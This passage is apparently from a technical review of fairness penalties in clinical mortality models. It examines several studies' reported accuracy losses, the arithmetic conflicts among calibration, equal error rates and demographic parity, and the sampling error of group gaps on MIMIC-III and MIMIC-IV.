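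These possible exaggerations make a later summary of the experiment look too strong. *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief by the same three researchers for Stanford's institute on human-centred AI, says that "there is no technical solution" to unfairness in clinical models that does not decrease accuracy. The experiment tested six penalties on one type of network. It did not test constraints or the many methods applied before or after training, and some of its demographic parity penalties left performance unchanged or improved it for a group. The brief's list of key findings includes only the weaker claim that fairness techniques "can degrade performance".

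### FairMed-XGB and a loss below 0.02

Goswami and colleagues report that their gender penalty, FairMed-XGB, lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. They applied it to a model built from many decision trees, using seven sets of patient records. Four came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department visits at the Boston hospital, and three from the multi-hospital eICU database. Their main measure was the difference between the shares of women and men for whom the model predicted the outcome:

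| Records | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED, diagnoses | 37 | 24 | 35% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, medication | 63 | 31 | 51% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, triage | 24 | 20 | 17% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, vital signs | 52 | 21 | 60% |
| eICU, care | 99 | 80 | 19% |
| eICU, diagnoses | 98 | 87 | 11% |
| eICU, treatment | 99 | 89 | 10% |

Goswami and colleagues summarise the MIMIC-IV-ED reductions as 40% to 51%, but their own figures range from 17% to 60%.

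The eICU gaps are far too large for an ordinary clinical outcome. A gap of 99 points means the model predicted the outcome for nearly everyone of one gender and almost nobody of the other. Gender gaps are usually small in the audits of mortality models.

The paper does not name the outcome, but its results give some evidence about what it is. For the eICU care records before the penalty, "Female Predicted" is 45.13% and "Male Predicted" is 54.86%. The two percentages add up to about 100 for every set of records. If they were the rates at which the model flagged women and men, the gap would be about 10 points, not 99. If they were women's and men's shares of the flagged patients, a 99-point gap would be impossible with these figures, because nearly all the flagged patients would have to be of one gender.

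The figures would make sense if the models were predicting the patient's gender. A model that did this almost perfectly would have a gap near 99 points, and one that predicted gender from medication or vital signs would have a moderate gap. This is only a guess, but if it's correct, the results don't show how much fairness penalties worsen predictions of death.

Another reported improvement seems to be a change of units. Goswami and colleagues report that the Theil index, which measures how unequally the scores are spread over patients, fell from 181,473 to 0.53 for the eICU care records. Their formula adds up a term for every patient, and the first figure is plausible only as such a sum. If the second figure were also a sum, almost all patients would have practically the same score. But the reported distance between the women's and men's score distributions was still 0.65 on a scale from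 0 to 1, which is impossible if everyone's scores are nearly equal. The second figure is more likely an average per patient.

The Theil index is also a strange thing to penalise. As written, it doesn't depend on gender, and it grows whenever some patients have much higher scores than others. A useful mortality model has to produce such differences, because some patients are far more likely to die.

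The paper gives no AUROC before or after the penalty, only the limit of 0.02. It also reports no error-rate gaps or calibration. Even if the eICU result is accurate, it shows a small loss and only a small improvement, because a gap of at least 80 points remained.

### Prostate cancer and a loss of 0.006

A study of survival after prostate cancer surgery provides better evidence that a penalty can have little effect on a model's performance. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 418,968 US patients, 78.5% of them White and 13.2% Black. Its neural network estimates each patient's hazard, the rate of death at a given time relative to other patients, without using ethnicity as an input.

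The penalty has the same form as the simplest demographic parity penalty but uses the logarithms of the hazards instead of risk scores. As an alternative to penalties, the study also tested training that focuses on the worst-served group.

Do and colleagues measured ranking with the C-index, the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk died sooner. It resembles AUROC but accounts for the time of death. The "across groups" columns compare each group's patients with patients in the other groups. The calibration error is the average absolute difference between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points.

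| | C-index across groups, no penalty | C-index across groups, penalty | Calibration error, no penalty | Calibration error, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.699 | 0.689 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 51.8 | 46.8 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.693 | 38.5 | 49.0 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.702 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Other | 0.686 | 0.698 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Over all patients, the C-index fell only from 0.694 to 0.688. Four of the five groups gained, and ranking within the Black group also improved, from 0.681 to 0.691. Before the penalty, Black patients in the highest-risk quarter had worse survival than other patients in that quarter, which suggests that the model had underestimated their risk. With the penalty, the difference was no longer significant. If a hospital offered extra support to that quarter, the penalty could help Black patients whom the original model had wrongly placed below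 the cut-off.

The calibration results are much less favourable. The penalty reduced calibration error for Black patients by 5 points but raised it by 10.5 points for Hispanic patients and by more than 6 for Asian and "Other" patients. The overall error was unchanged at 43.7 points, but it mostly reflects White patients, who make up most of the cohort. Do and colleagues conclude that the fairness methods did not meaningfully compromise calibration overall and describe the penalty's effects in the smaller groups as more variable, but the penalty appears to have clearly worsened calibration for Hispanic patients.

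An average error of 44 percentage points is also very poor for a survival model. The study's other measure of accuracy, the integrated Brier score, averages the squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and what happened. The unpenalised model scored 0.287 and the penalised one 0.286. Giving every patient a 50% chance of survival at all times would score about 0.25, which is better. The penalty may reduce ranking accuracy only slightly, but neither model produces probabilities that a doctor could use.

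Some of the results may come from patients used in training, because the study describes a split into training and validation patients but no separate test set, and its results table lists the full cohort. The unpenalised C-indices for Black and White patients are also puzzling. Assuming that pairs are roughly proportional to group sizes, about nine in ten of the pairs behind the Black figure include a White patient, and about three in five of those behind the White figure include a Black patient. The two figures therefore share most of their pairs, yet they differ by 0.021. With the penalty they differ by 0.003, which is easier to understand.

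### Why the studies disagree

The main features of the three experiments are as follows:

| | Pfohl's 25 combinations | FairMed-XGB | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty targets | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | Demographic parity, and equal scores for all patients | Demographic parity |
| λ | Ten values, all reported | Chosen by a search, not reported | Effectively 1, not varied |
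| Loss in ranking | Nearly universal for two criteria, mixed for demographic parity | Less than 0.02 | 0.006 overall |
| Calibration | Usually worse for two criteria, mixed for demographic parity | Not reported | Worse in three of five groups |

The choice of criterion explains much of the disagreement. Pfohl and colleagues found the most consistent losses when they penalised unequal scores among patients who died, and neither of the studies that found small losses used that penalty. Pfohl and colleagues' demographic parity penalties sometimes caused only small losses, as in the newer studies. Differences between databases can't account for this pattern, because the penalties had different effects on the same patients.

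The studies' results also depend on their choice of λ. Pfohl and colleagues report results for a range of λ values, including some that no hospital would choose. The search behind FairMed-XGB rewards a high AUROC, so it tends to reject any λ that lowers AUROC by much. In the prostate cancer study, a λ of 1 is milder than it looks because the prediction loss is averaged over only the patients who died, which makes it larger relative to the penalty. If one patient in ten died, a λ of 1 would be roughly as strong as 0.1 in the larger experiment. A penalty could therefore reduce performance only slightly at one mild setting even if the reduction grows steadily with λ.

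The baseline model's calibration is also part of the explanation. Pfohl studied models of ten-year heart disease and stroke risk, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. Small equalised-odds penalties sometimes seemed to increase net benefit, but Pfohl attributes these gains to poor calibration in the unpenalised model. Once calibration was taken into account, the unpenalised model typically did better than the penalised ones. Strong penalties harmed both calibration and ranking.

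The prostate cancer model may be an example of the same effect. Its baseline was badly calibrated and did not use ethnicity. Black patients were younger than White patients (median age 60 versus 63), so the model may have underestimated their average risk. A penalty that pulls the groups' averages together would then have moved their predictions closer to their actual risk. Hispanic patients were also slightly younger than White patients but survived longer. Raising their average predicted risk would have made their predictions worse, which would fit the rise in their calibration error. This remains a guess because Do and colleagues did not report the groups' average predictions. In the larger experiment, ethnicity was an input and the baselines were well calibrated, so a penalty had fewer such errors to correct.

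Both claims of little performance loss are mainly about ranking. Ranking can stay accurate while calibration gets much worse, as happened for Hispanic patients in the prostate cancer study.

None of these studies reliably measures how much a gender or ethnicity penalty worsens predictions of death on MIMIC-III. A useful follow-up would train the same network on the 26,170-patient cohort with each penalty, use much larger batches, and recalibrate both the penalised and unpenalised models before comparing them. For each group and each λ, it should then report the AUROC, the calibration, and the error rates at a threshold that staff might use.

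## Why can calibration, equal error rates and equal predictions not all hold at once?

If two groups of patients die at different rates, only a perfect model can be calibrated in both groups while also giving survivors the same average score in each group and patients who died the same average score in each group. A model that gives both groups the same average prediction can't be calibrated in both. These conflicts are arithmetic, so a better algorithm can't remove them, but their size depends on how far apart the death rates are. For gender and the two merged ethnicity groups on MIMIC-III, the conflict can be as small as one percentage point, so large losses under a fairness penalty probably have other causes.

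The results came from an argument about COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that both sides could be right, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

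### Average scores

The best-known proof is in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). In a group of N patients with base rate p, a mortality model's average score is m₁ for those who died and m₀ for the survivors.

1. If the scores are calibrated, 10% of the patients with a score of 10% die, so their scores add up to the number of deaths among them. The same is true at every other score. All the scores in the group therefore add up to its total number of deaths, Np.
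2. The patients who died contribute Np × m₁ to that total, and the survivors contribute N(1 − p) × m₀.
3. Dividing by N gives p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p.
4. Rearranging gives

m₀ / (1 − m₁) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of death. Two groups with different base rates have different odds, so they cannot share both m₀ and m₁. The one exception is perfect prediction, where m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, so step 3 holds for any base rate.

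Suppose one group has a base rate of 12% and another 8%, and that patients who died have an average score of 0.40 in both. The survivors' averages must then be

0.60 × 0.12/0.88 = 0.082 and 0.60 × 0.08/0.92 = 0.052

If survivors in both groups instead had the same average prediction, say 0.06, the average for patients who died would be 0.56 in the 12% group and 0.31 in the 8% group.

The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a neural network, a bedside score or a doctor's estimates. Leaving gender out of the inputs doesn't remove the conflict. Steps 2 to 4 need only the total from step 1, so the conflict also applies to a roughly calibrated model that predicts the right number of deaths in each group, even if its individual scores are badly off.

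When base rates are equal across groups, a model can meet all the criteria, but perhaps only in a useless way, such as by predicting the base rate for every patient.

A hospital could avoid the conflict by giving up calibration. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 30% corresponds to different risks for women and men, staff have a reason to treat patients with the same score differently according to gender.

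### Flags instead of scores

Chouldechova's version of the conflict concerns flagged patients. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who die, which is another name for precision. Out of N patients, the model correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the N(1 − p) survivors gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

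If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. For example, if the PPV and FNR are both 50%, the FPR is 6.8% at a base rate of 12% and 4.3% at a base rate of 8%. In the imaginary ward of 40 women and 60 men, the PPV was 40% for both groups but the women had a higher death rate, so the error rates could not all match.

Equal error rates are possible if the PPVs differ. With an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 6% in both groups, 53% of flagged patients die in the group with 12% mortality and 42% in the group with 8% mortality. A nurse who responds to a flag would then be right more often in the first group.

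Calibration within groups does not require equal PPVs, so it can coexist with equalised odds at one threshold. Suppose the model gives flagged patients a score of 53% in the 12% group and 42% in the 8% group, and gives everyone else their group's remaining risk, 6.8% and 4.4% respectively. These scores are calibrated in both groups, and at a threshold of 30% both error rates match. But this takes luck or careful arrangement, and changing the threshold can break it. If the hospital raised its threshold to 50%, the model would still flag half the patients who die in the 12% group, but none of those in the 8% group.

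### Equal predictions

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration more directly. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, and demographic parity requires the groups' average scores to be the same. If both groups have an average score of 10%, the model underpredicts mortality by two percentage points in the group where 12% die and overpredicts it by two points in the group where 8% die.

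In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) measure this error as the average of outcome minus score, which is positive when a model underpredicts. Under demographic parity, the errors of these two groups always differ by four points. Raising everyone's average prediction to 12% would remove the average error for the 12% group, but the model would then overpredict by four points for the other group.

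Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when two groups have different death rates. A group's average score is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, where p is its death rate, m₁ is the average score of patients who died and m₀ is the average score of survivors. If both groups share m₁ and m₀, as equalised odds requires, their average scores differ by the difference in death rates times (m₁ − m₀). Demographic parity requires that difference to be zero, which is possible only if patients who died and survivors have the same average score, and that would make the model useless.

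Equal opportunity is different because it does not constrain survivors' scores. In each group, a model could give an average score of 0.40 to patients who died and 0.10 to all patients. Survivors would then average 0.059 in the group with 12% mortality and 0.074 in the group with 8% mortality. The healthier group's survivors would have the higher average score, the reverse of the order in a calibrated model.

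Whether a demographic parity penalty helps or harms equal opportunity depends on the original scores. The penalty lowers scores in the group with the higher overall average. If patients who died in that group also had higher scores than those who died in the other group, the penalty narrows the gap between them, at least at first. If they had lower scores, it widens the gap. Pfohl and colleagues found that demographic parity penalties moved scores towards equal opportunity between ethnicity groups in the Stanford models of hospital death, but away from it between women and men in the insurance-claims models.

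### Calibration with one equal error rate

Calibration links m₀ and m₁ but leaves one of them free to vary, so one more equality can be imposed. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to achieve this and describes the drawbacks.

Suppose the best available model is calibrated in both groups, and patients who died have an average score of 0.45 in the 12% group and 0.40 in the 8% group. If nobody can improve the predictions for the 8% group, the only way to equalise the averages is to make the other group's predictions worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking patients at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The share of patients to pick is

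(0.45 − 0.40) / (0.45 − 0.12) = 15%

In the group with 12% mortality, 15% of patients would get a score of 12% whatever their blood pressure or blood tests showed. The scores would stay calibrated, and the average score among patients who died would then be 40% in both groups.

This method achieves equality by making predictions worse for randomly chosen patients, and it is hard to imagine a hospital accepting that. However, Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error. A less arbitrary method might distribute the errors differently within the 12% group, but the group's average errors would be at least as large.

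In this example, the gap between the two groups' survivors also grows, from 2.3 to 3.0 points. Pleiss and colleagues write that equalising one error rate necessarily widens the gap in the other, but this does not follow from their equations. If the average prediction for patients who died had started at 0.45 in the 8% group and 0.40 in the 12% group, equalising the two averages would have narrowed the gap between survivors from 3.4 to 3.0 points.

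Sometimes even one of these equalities can't be achieved with the existing predictions. In the earlier example, where patients who died averaged 0.40 in both groups, the survivors in the 12% group averaged 0.082. Giving everyone in the 8% group that group's base rate, which is the least informative calibrated model, would raise its survivors' average only to 0.080. The hospital would have to improve its predictions for the 12% group before the survivors' averages could match.

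Pleiss and colleagues found no calibrated way to equalise false positives between Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data. In records of 906 adults with and without heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older patients on a weighted sum of errors, counting a missed case three times as much as a false alarm. The two groups' sums were already nearly equal, so equalising them added little error. The rates of missed cases and false alarms could still differ between the groups, and matching a second sum with different weights while keeping the predictions calibrated would require perfect prediction.

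### Why ordinary training favours calibration

A model trained without a fairness penalty tends towards calibration rather than equal error rates. Suppose it gives a set of women a score of 30% and 40% of them die. Raising their scores to 40% would reduce their average prediction loss from 0.696 to 0.673, so training favours this correction as long as the model can distinguish these women from men with the same score. Training does not favour equal error rates in the same way.

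Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this into a theorem. They compare a model's loss with the lowest loss that anyone could achieve from the patients' records and groups, and call the difference the excess loss. If the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome, then

average calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

where the calibration gap is the distance between a patient's score and the death rate among patients in the same group with that score. An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore limits the average gap to four percentage points. For a single group that makes up a share s of the patients, the limit is 2 × √(excess loss / s). This is 3.7 points for the "Other" group in the cohort of Pfohl and colleagues, which is 29% of patients. For the Asian patients in the default MIMIC-Extract cohort, at 2.4%, it is almost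 13 points, so the theorem promises little to small groups.

A low excess loss requires a flexible enough model, enough training data, and records that reveal the group fairly well whenever the group matters to the prediction. Liu and colleagues tested this on 48,842 people in a census dataset, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by gender and race, and leaving out those two fields made calibration only slightly worse. As the training set grew, differences in calibration shrank, but the gap in average scores among people with the same outcome, which measures departure from equalised odds, did not.

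The clinical models of Pfohl and colleagues fit this pattern, since they were well calibrated in every group before any penalty. But the pattern holds only for patients like those in the training data. The theorem does not ensure calibration when a hospital uses a score developed elsewhere, and OASIS overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients in MIMIC-III.

Fairness penalties move scores away from the values ordinary training would produce. If a group's average score is correct, shifting every score in the group by c adds c² to the average squared error, so small shifts add very little. A shift of one percentage point adds 0.0001, while a shift of ten points adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. This may partly explain why mild penalties often seem to worsen predictions very little.

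### How large the conflict is on MIMIC-III

In the 24-hour cohort of Pfohl and colleagues, 10.2% of women and 8.89% of men died in hospital, as did 10.6% of "Other" patients and 8.95% of White patients. The table shows what these death rates imply. For the case of calibration and equal scores among patients who died, it uses an average score of 0.40 for those patients. For the case of equal scores among survivors, it uses an average score of 0.063 for survivors. Both averages are illustrative, but plausible for a good model.

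| If the model has | Then these must differ | Women and men (points) | "Other" and White (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, and equal average scores among patients who died | Survivors' average scores | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Calibration, and equal average scores among survivors | Average scores of patients who died | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| Equal average scores overall | Average prediction errors | 1.3 | 1.7 |
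| An FNR of 50% and an FPR of 5% in both groups | PPVs | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The same small difference in death rates can thus produce a gap of one point if it is spread over the survivors, or nine if it falls on the patients who died, because survivors outnumber deaths by more than nine to one. On these figures, a calibrated model with equal opportunity between women and men looks realistic, but equalising the survivors' scores would lose far more information. If patients who died started with an average score of 0.40 in every group, the method of Pleiss and colleagues would have to discard the records of about 32% of men to equalise survivors by gender, or about 40% of White patients to equalise them by ethnicity.

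Liu and colleagues also give a lower limit on the gap for the best possible model. It is the product of two numbers:

- Q, the average distance between a patient's group base rate and the overall base rate. It is 0.64 points for gender and 0.68 for ethnicity.
- C, the share of the variation in deaths that the records cannot explain. For a calibrated model it equals (1 − m₁)/(1 − p), or about 0.66 if patients who died average 0.40.

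The limit is therefore a little over 0.4 points in both cases. It measures each group's distance from the overall average. This corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 points between women and men, and 1.1 points between "Other" and White patients. Better measurements would lower C and reduce the conflict.

Merging ethnicity groups hides some of the differences in survivors' predicted risk. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that 7.5% of Hispanic patients and 13.1% of Asian patients died in its test of OASIS on MIMIC-III. If the average predicted risk among patients who died were 40% in both groups, calibrated predictions would average 4.9% among Hispanic survivors and 9.0% among Asian survivors. This gap of about four percentage points is more than three times the gap between "Other" and White patients.

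Comparing more similar patients may reduce the conflict. Chouldechova notes that each of these criteria can also apply among people who share other characteristics. If women and men of the same age and type of admission die at similar rates in MIMIC-III, a calibrated model could come close to equal error rates among them.

The recorded death rates also depend on treatment. Neher and Wolfson note that if patients in one group are more likely to receive an effective treatment, fewer of them die, and a model that correctly predicted their untreated risk will seem to overpredict. Some of the difference in base rates on MIMIC-III could therefore reflect differences in care. The arithmetic is the same whatever the cause, but if care did differ, the scores of a model calibrated to the recorded deaths would reflect that inequality.

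### Losses that the theorems do not require

None of these theorems implies that a fairer model must rank patients badly. Suppose a calibrated model explains the same share of the variation in deaths for women and for men, with C at 0.66 for both. Women's average scores are then about 0.9 points higher than men's, both among patients who died and among survivors. Subtracting 0.5 points from every woman's score and adding 0.4 to every man's would close both gaps.

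This correction would leave AUROC within each gender unchanged, because it keeps the patients of each gender in the same order. It would add only about 0.00002 to an average squared error of 0.057. Equalising the overall average scores of women and men in the same way would add about 0.00004. (Both figures ignore the very lowest scores, which cannot fall below zero.)

Yet Pfohl and colleagues found that penalties for equal opportunity and equalised odds lowered AUROC within nearly every group. Different base rates can explain little of this drop on MIMIC-III if the penalty targets average scores. At least three other causes are possible.

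A penalty may require more than equal averages. Penalties on the maximum mean discrepancy compare whole distributions of scores, and shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount doesn't generally make the two groups' distributions match.

Deaths may also be harder to predict in one group than in another. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) explains the consequence using each group's ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUROC. Strict equalised odds allows only combinations of true positive rate and FPR that are achievable in every group. If the model predicts men's deaths better than women's, this rules out its best combinations for men. The loss can occur even when the base rates are identical, and only better predictions for women would avoid it.

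The remaining cause is imperfect training, for example in batches with very few deaths. A team can estimate the damage from this cause by comparing the penalised model with a simple correction to the unpenalised model's scores, like the one above. If the correction closes the same gap with less damage, the training method caused the extra damage.

### Whether approximate fairness is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which does not require exact equality. If calibration and both equalities hold to within a relative error of ε, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. For small ε, "nearly equal" means that the base rates differ by no more than √ε.

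The theorem rules out very little on MIMIC-III. The death rates of women and men differ by 0.0131, so it excludes only a tolerance ε below about 0.00017, or 0.017%. It does not constrain a hospital that would accept a difference of 5%.

The correction of 0.5 and 0.4 points shows that such a compromise can exist. It equalises women's and men's average scores among survivors and among patients who died, and the model's predicted death rate for each gender stays within about 5% of the actual rate. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to relax both. But in COMPAS, one of their main examples, the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, and their advice seems too strong for a difference of 1.3 points.

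If a model is calibrated and has equal opportunity by gender, its average score is one percentage point higher for surviving women than for surviving men, or 16% higher in relative terms. Only the first figure sounds negligible, so whether a hospital would tolerate the gap depends largely on which one it uses. Pfohl and colleagues penalised differences between the logarithms of scores, so their penalties depend on the relative gap and are stronger than the absolute gap would suggest.

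Roughly equal average scores also don't guarantee similar error rates at the threshold staff use, so a hospital relying on this argument would need to check error rates separately.

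## Can gaps be trusted when groups are small, and what happens where gender and ethnicity overlap?

On MIMIC-III, gaps between ethnicity groups in the share of deaths that a model misses often depend on a few dozen deaths in the smaller group, so a change of one or two percentage points after adding a penalty means little. Splitting each ethnicity group by gender leaves even fewer deaths to compare. Separate penalties for gender and ethnicity can also leave a large gap for a combined group such as Black women, though there is little evidence so far that mortality models have such gaps.

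### The sampling error of an FNR gap

The precision of a false negative rate (FNR) depends on how many patients died, however many survivors the test set contains. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

√(FNR × (1 − FNR) / number of deaths)

For a gap between two groups, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

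Makhija and colleagues report, without error bars, that their penalty reduced the White–Black FNR gap from 4.0 to 2.8 points. Their test set had 2,048 patients, about 512 of whom died. The paper doesn't give each group's share, but the data came from MIMIC-Extract, whose default cohort is 7.7% Black. (*Peeking into a black box* has a similar figure, 8.2%, for the 48-hour benchmark.) The estimates below are this report's own. The table uses the default cohort's shares and an FNR of 75%, and assumes that all groups have the same death rate and that half of the Black patients are women.

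| Group | Share of patients | Deaths in the test set | Standard error of the FNR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71.5% | 366 | 2.3 |
| All others, merged | 20.8% | 106 | 4.2 |
| Black | 7.7% | 40 | 6.9 |
| Black women | 3.9% | 20 | 9.7 |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 17 | 10.5 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 13 | 12.2 |

The standard error of the White–Black gap is therefore about 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 points either side of the estimate, compared with a reported improvement of 1.2 points.

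A standard error of 7 points is probably too low. In the benchmark cohort of *Peeking into a black box*, 9.2% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 13.2% of all stays. If the same ratio held in the test set, the number of deaths among Black patients would be closer to 30 than 40, and the standard error of their FNR would be about 8 points.

Makhija and colleagues tested both versions of the model on the same patients. This reduces the effect of chance, because an unusually difficult set of patients affects both versions, but it doesn't reduce it enough here. Recall rose from 11.7% to 25.6% with the penalty, so the penalty must have changed whether at least about 14% of the patients who died were flagged. Even if every change were from missed to flagged, the standard error of the change in the gap would be nearly 6 percentage points.

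The false positive rate (FPR) gaps are more precise because there are three survivors for every death. The standard error of the White–Black FPR gap is at most about 5 points, so sampling variation in the test set can't easily explain the gap's fall from 22.0 to 1.6 points. The result is still in doubt because the paper reports conflicting error rates.

Absolute gaps also can't be negative, so even if a model had exactly the same FNR for White and Black patients, test sets of this size would show an average gap of almost 6 points. Both reported gaps, 4.0 and 2.8 points, are smaller than that. They are compatible with no real difference before or after the penalty, and also with a fairly large one.

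A bigger test set would help, but MIMIC-III has a limited number of patients. Reducing the standard error of one group's FNR to one percentage point requires about 1,900 deaths at an FNR of 75%. The default MIMIC-Extract cohort has 2,667 Black patients. If 9.1% of them died, as in the test of the OASIS severity score on MIMIC-III, there were about 240 deaths. Even testing on all of these patients, through repeated splits of the data, would leave a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

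### What merging ethnicity groups hides

Researchers usually respond to these numbers by merging groups, which makes the estimates steadier. In the table, the standard error is 12.2 points for Asian patients alone and 4.2 points for the merged group.

But the merged FNR mostly reflects the group with the most deaths. In the benchmark cohort, the death rate was 13.8% for Asian patients, 8.1% for Hispanic patients and 18.7% for "Other". If a team merged the three, "Other" would account for about 82% of the deaths and Hispanic patients for 8%. Many patients in "Other" probably have no recorded ethnicity. Suppose a model missed 90% of deaths among Hispanic patients and 75% among the rest. The merged FNR would be about 76%, only about one point higher than if the model had missed 75% in every group, despite the 15-point gap for Hispanic patients.

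A penalty on the merged group has the same problem. It can bring the merged FNR into line with the White FNR by improving predictions for patients of unknown ethnicity, without improving them for Hispanic patients. Splitting the group would reveal this in principle, but the test set includes only 17 deaths among Hispanic patients, so a real 15-point difference in FNR would be hard to tell from chance.

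### Equal for women, equal for Black patients, unequal for Black women

Makhija and colleagues penalise gaps between women and men and between ethnicity groups, but not between combinations of gender and ethnicity. An invented example with 200 deaths shows how gaps between these combined groups can go unpenalised. Each cell gives the deaths the model missed.

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
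| Women | 8 of 10 (80%) | 42 of 90 (47%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Men | 2 of 10 (20%) | 48 of 90 (53%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Total | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The FNR is 50% for women, men, Black patients and White patients, so the FNR part of the penalty is zero. Yet the model misses 80% of deaths among Black women and 20% among Black men. Because White patients far outnumber Black patients, a small difference in the opposite direction between White women and White men balances the gender totals. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

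The pattern requires the effect of gender on the model's errors to differ between ethnicity groups. If being Black raised the FNR by the same amount for women and men, and each ethnicity group had a similar mix of women and men, that amount would have to be zero for Black and White patients to have equal overall FNRs. Separate penalties for gender and ethnicity would then protect Black women too. Whether separate penalties are enough in practice therefore depends on how often gender and ethnicity interact this way in real models.

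In *Fairness at Every Intersection*, Sampath, Mohammad and Ramachandranpillai (2024) argue that correcting for one attribute at a time fails for groups defined by several. But they found no severe disparities between such groups in the emergency records of MIMIC-IV, and had to create a biased sample to test their correction.

*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) seems to provide stronger evidence. It covers two models built on All of Us, a large US research database. One predicts bleeding linked to SSRIs (a class of antidepressants), and the other predicts stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Gaps between combined race and gender groups were larger than gaps between groups defined by race or gender alone.

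However, this result largely follows from how the gap is measured. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for combined groups such as Black women and White women, and averages can't be further apart than the most extreme rates that go into them. The largest gap between combined groups is therefore at least as large as the gap between women and men, even in a model with no interaction between gender and ethnicity. Chance also widens it, since the combined groups are smaller. It would be better to test whether the gaps exceed what separate gender and ethnicity effects, plus sampling error, would produce.

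The paper also suggests that gaps in the true positive rate may be more informative when the outcome is rare, because the models had extremely low false positive rates in every group. That is reasonable, but the true positive rate is also hardest to estimate when the outcome is rare.

### Thirty groups in MIMIC-IV

Al Noman and colleagues divided patients into the 30 combinations of five ethnicity groups, two genders and three kinds of insurance. Their test set had 4,400 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, 494 of which ended in death. The groups ranged from 9 to 817 patients and from 1 to 101 deaths, with a median of 5 deaths.

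Across the 30 groups, sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model flagged) ranged from 33% to 100%. A model that was equally sensitive in every group could produce much the same range if the groups were small. For example, if each of 30 groups had five deaths and the model had an 80% chance of flagging each death, on average about ten groups would show a sensitivity of 100%, and one or two would show 40% or less. That model would almost certainly fail the rule used by Sampath and colleagues, which treats a model as fair if the lowest rate in any group is at least 80% of the highest.

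Al Noman and colleagues are aware of the problem, and their main analysis is limited to groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. Two of these groups consist of Black women:

| Black women's insurance | Patients | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 113 | 17 of 18 | 94.4% | 74% to 99% | 11.6% |
| Other | 106 | 2 of 5 | 40.0% | 12% to 77% | 18.8% |

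The overall sensitivity for Black patients, 80.5%, does not show this contrast. The intervals, recalculated here with the Wilson method used in the paper, overlap slightly. If these were the only two groups, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With so many groups to compare, we should expect a few pairs like this. Al Noman and colleagues call the lower figure imprecise.

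The contrast also isn't between genders or ethnicity groups, since all these patients are Black women. It is between kinds of insurance. Adding up the deaths by gender and ethnicity, for groups with at least five deaths, gives a different picture:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19 of 23 flagged (83%) | 8 of 11 flagged (73%) |
| White | 94 of 132 flagged (71%) | 133 of 172 flagged (77%) |

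In these data, the model caught a larger share of deaths among Black women than among White women. The difference could easily be chance, but the data don't show that the model is worse at detecting deaths among Black women.

The false positive rates are better supported. The overall rate for patients in the "Other" ethnicity group was 28.2%. Within that group, it was 37.1% for women and 33.9% for men on Medicare, compared with 21.1% for women and 23.3% for men in the "Other" insurance category. The pattern was similar but weaker among White patients. Medicare is mainly for people over 65, so much of this difference may reflect age. An audit that combined gender and ethnicity but left out insurance and age would not show this difference.

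### Corrections that look fair on one measure

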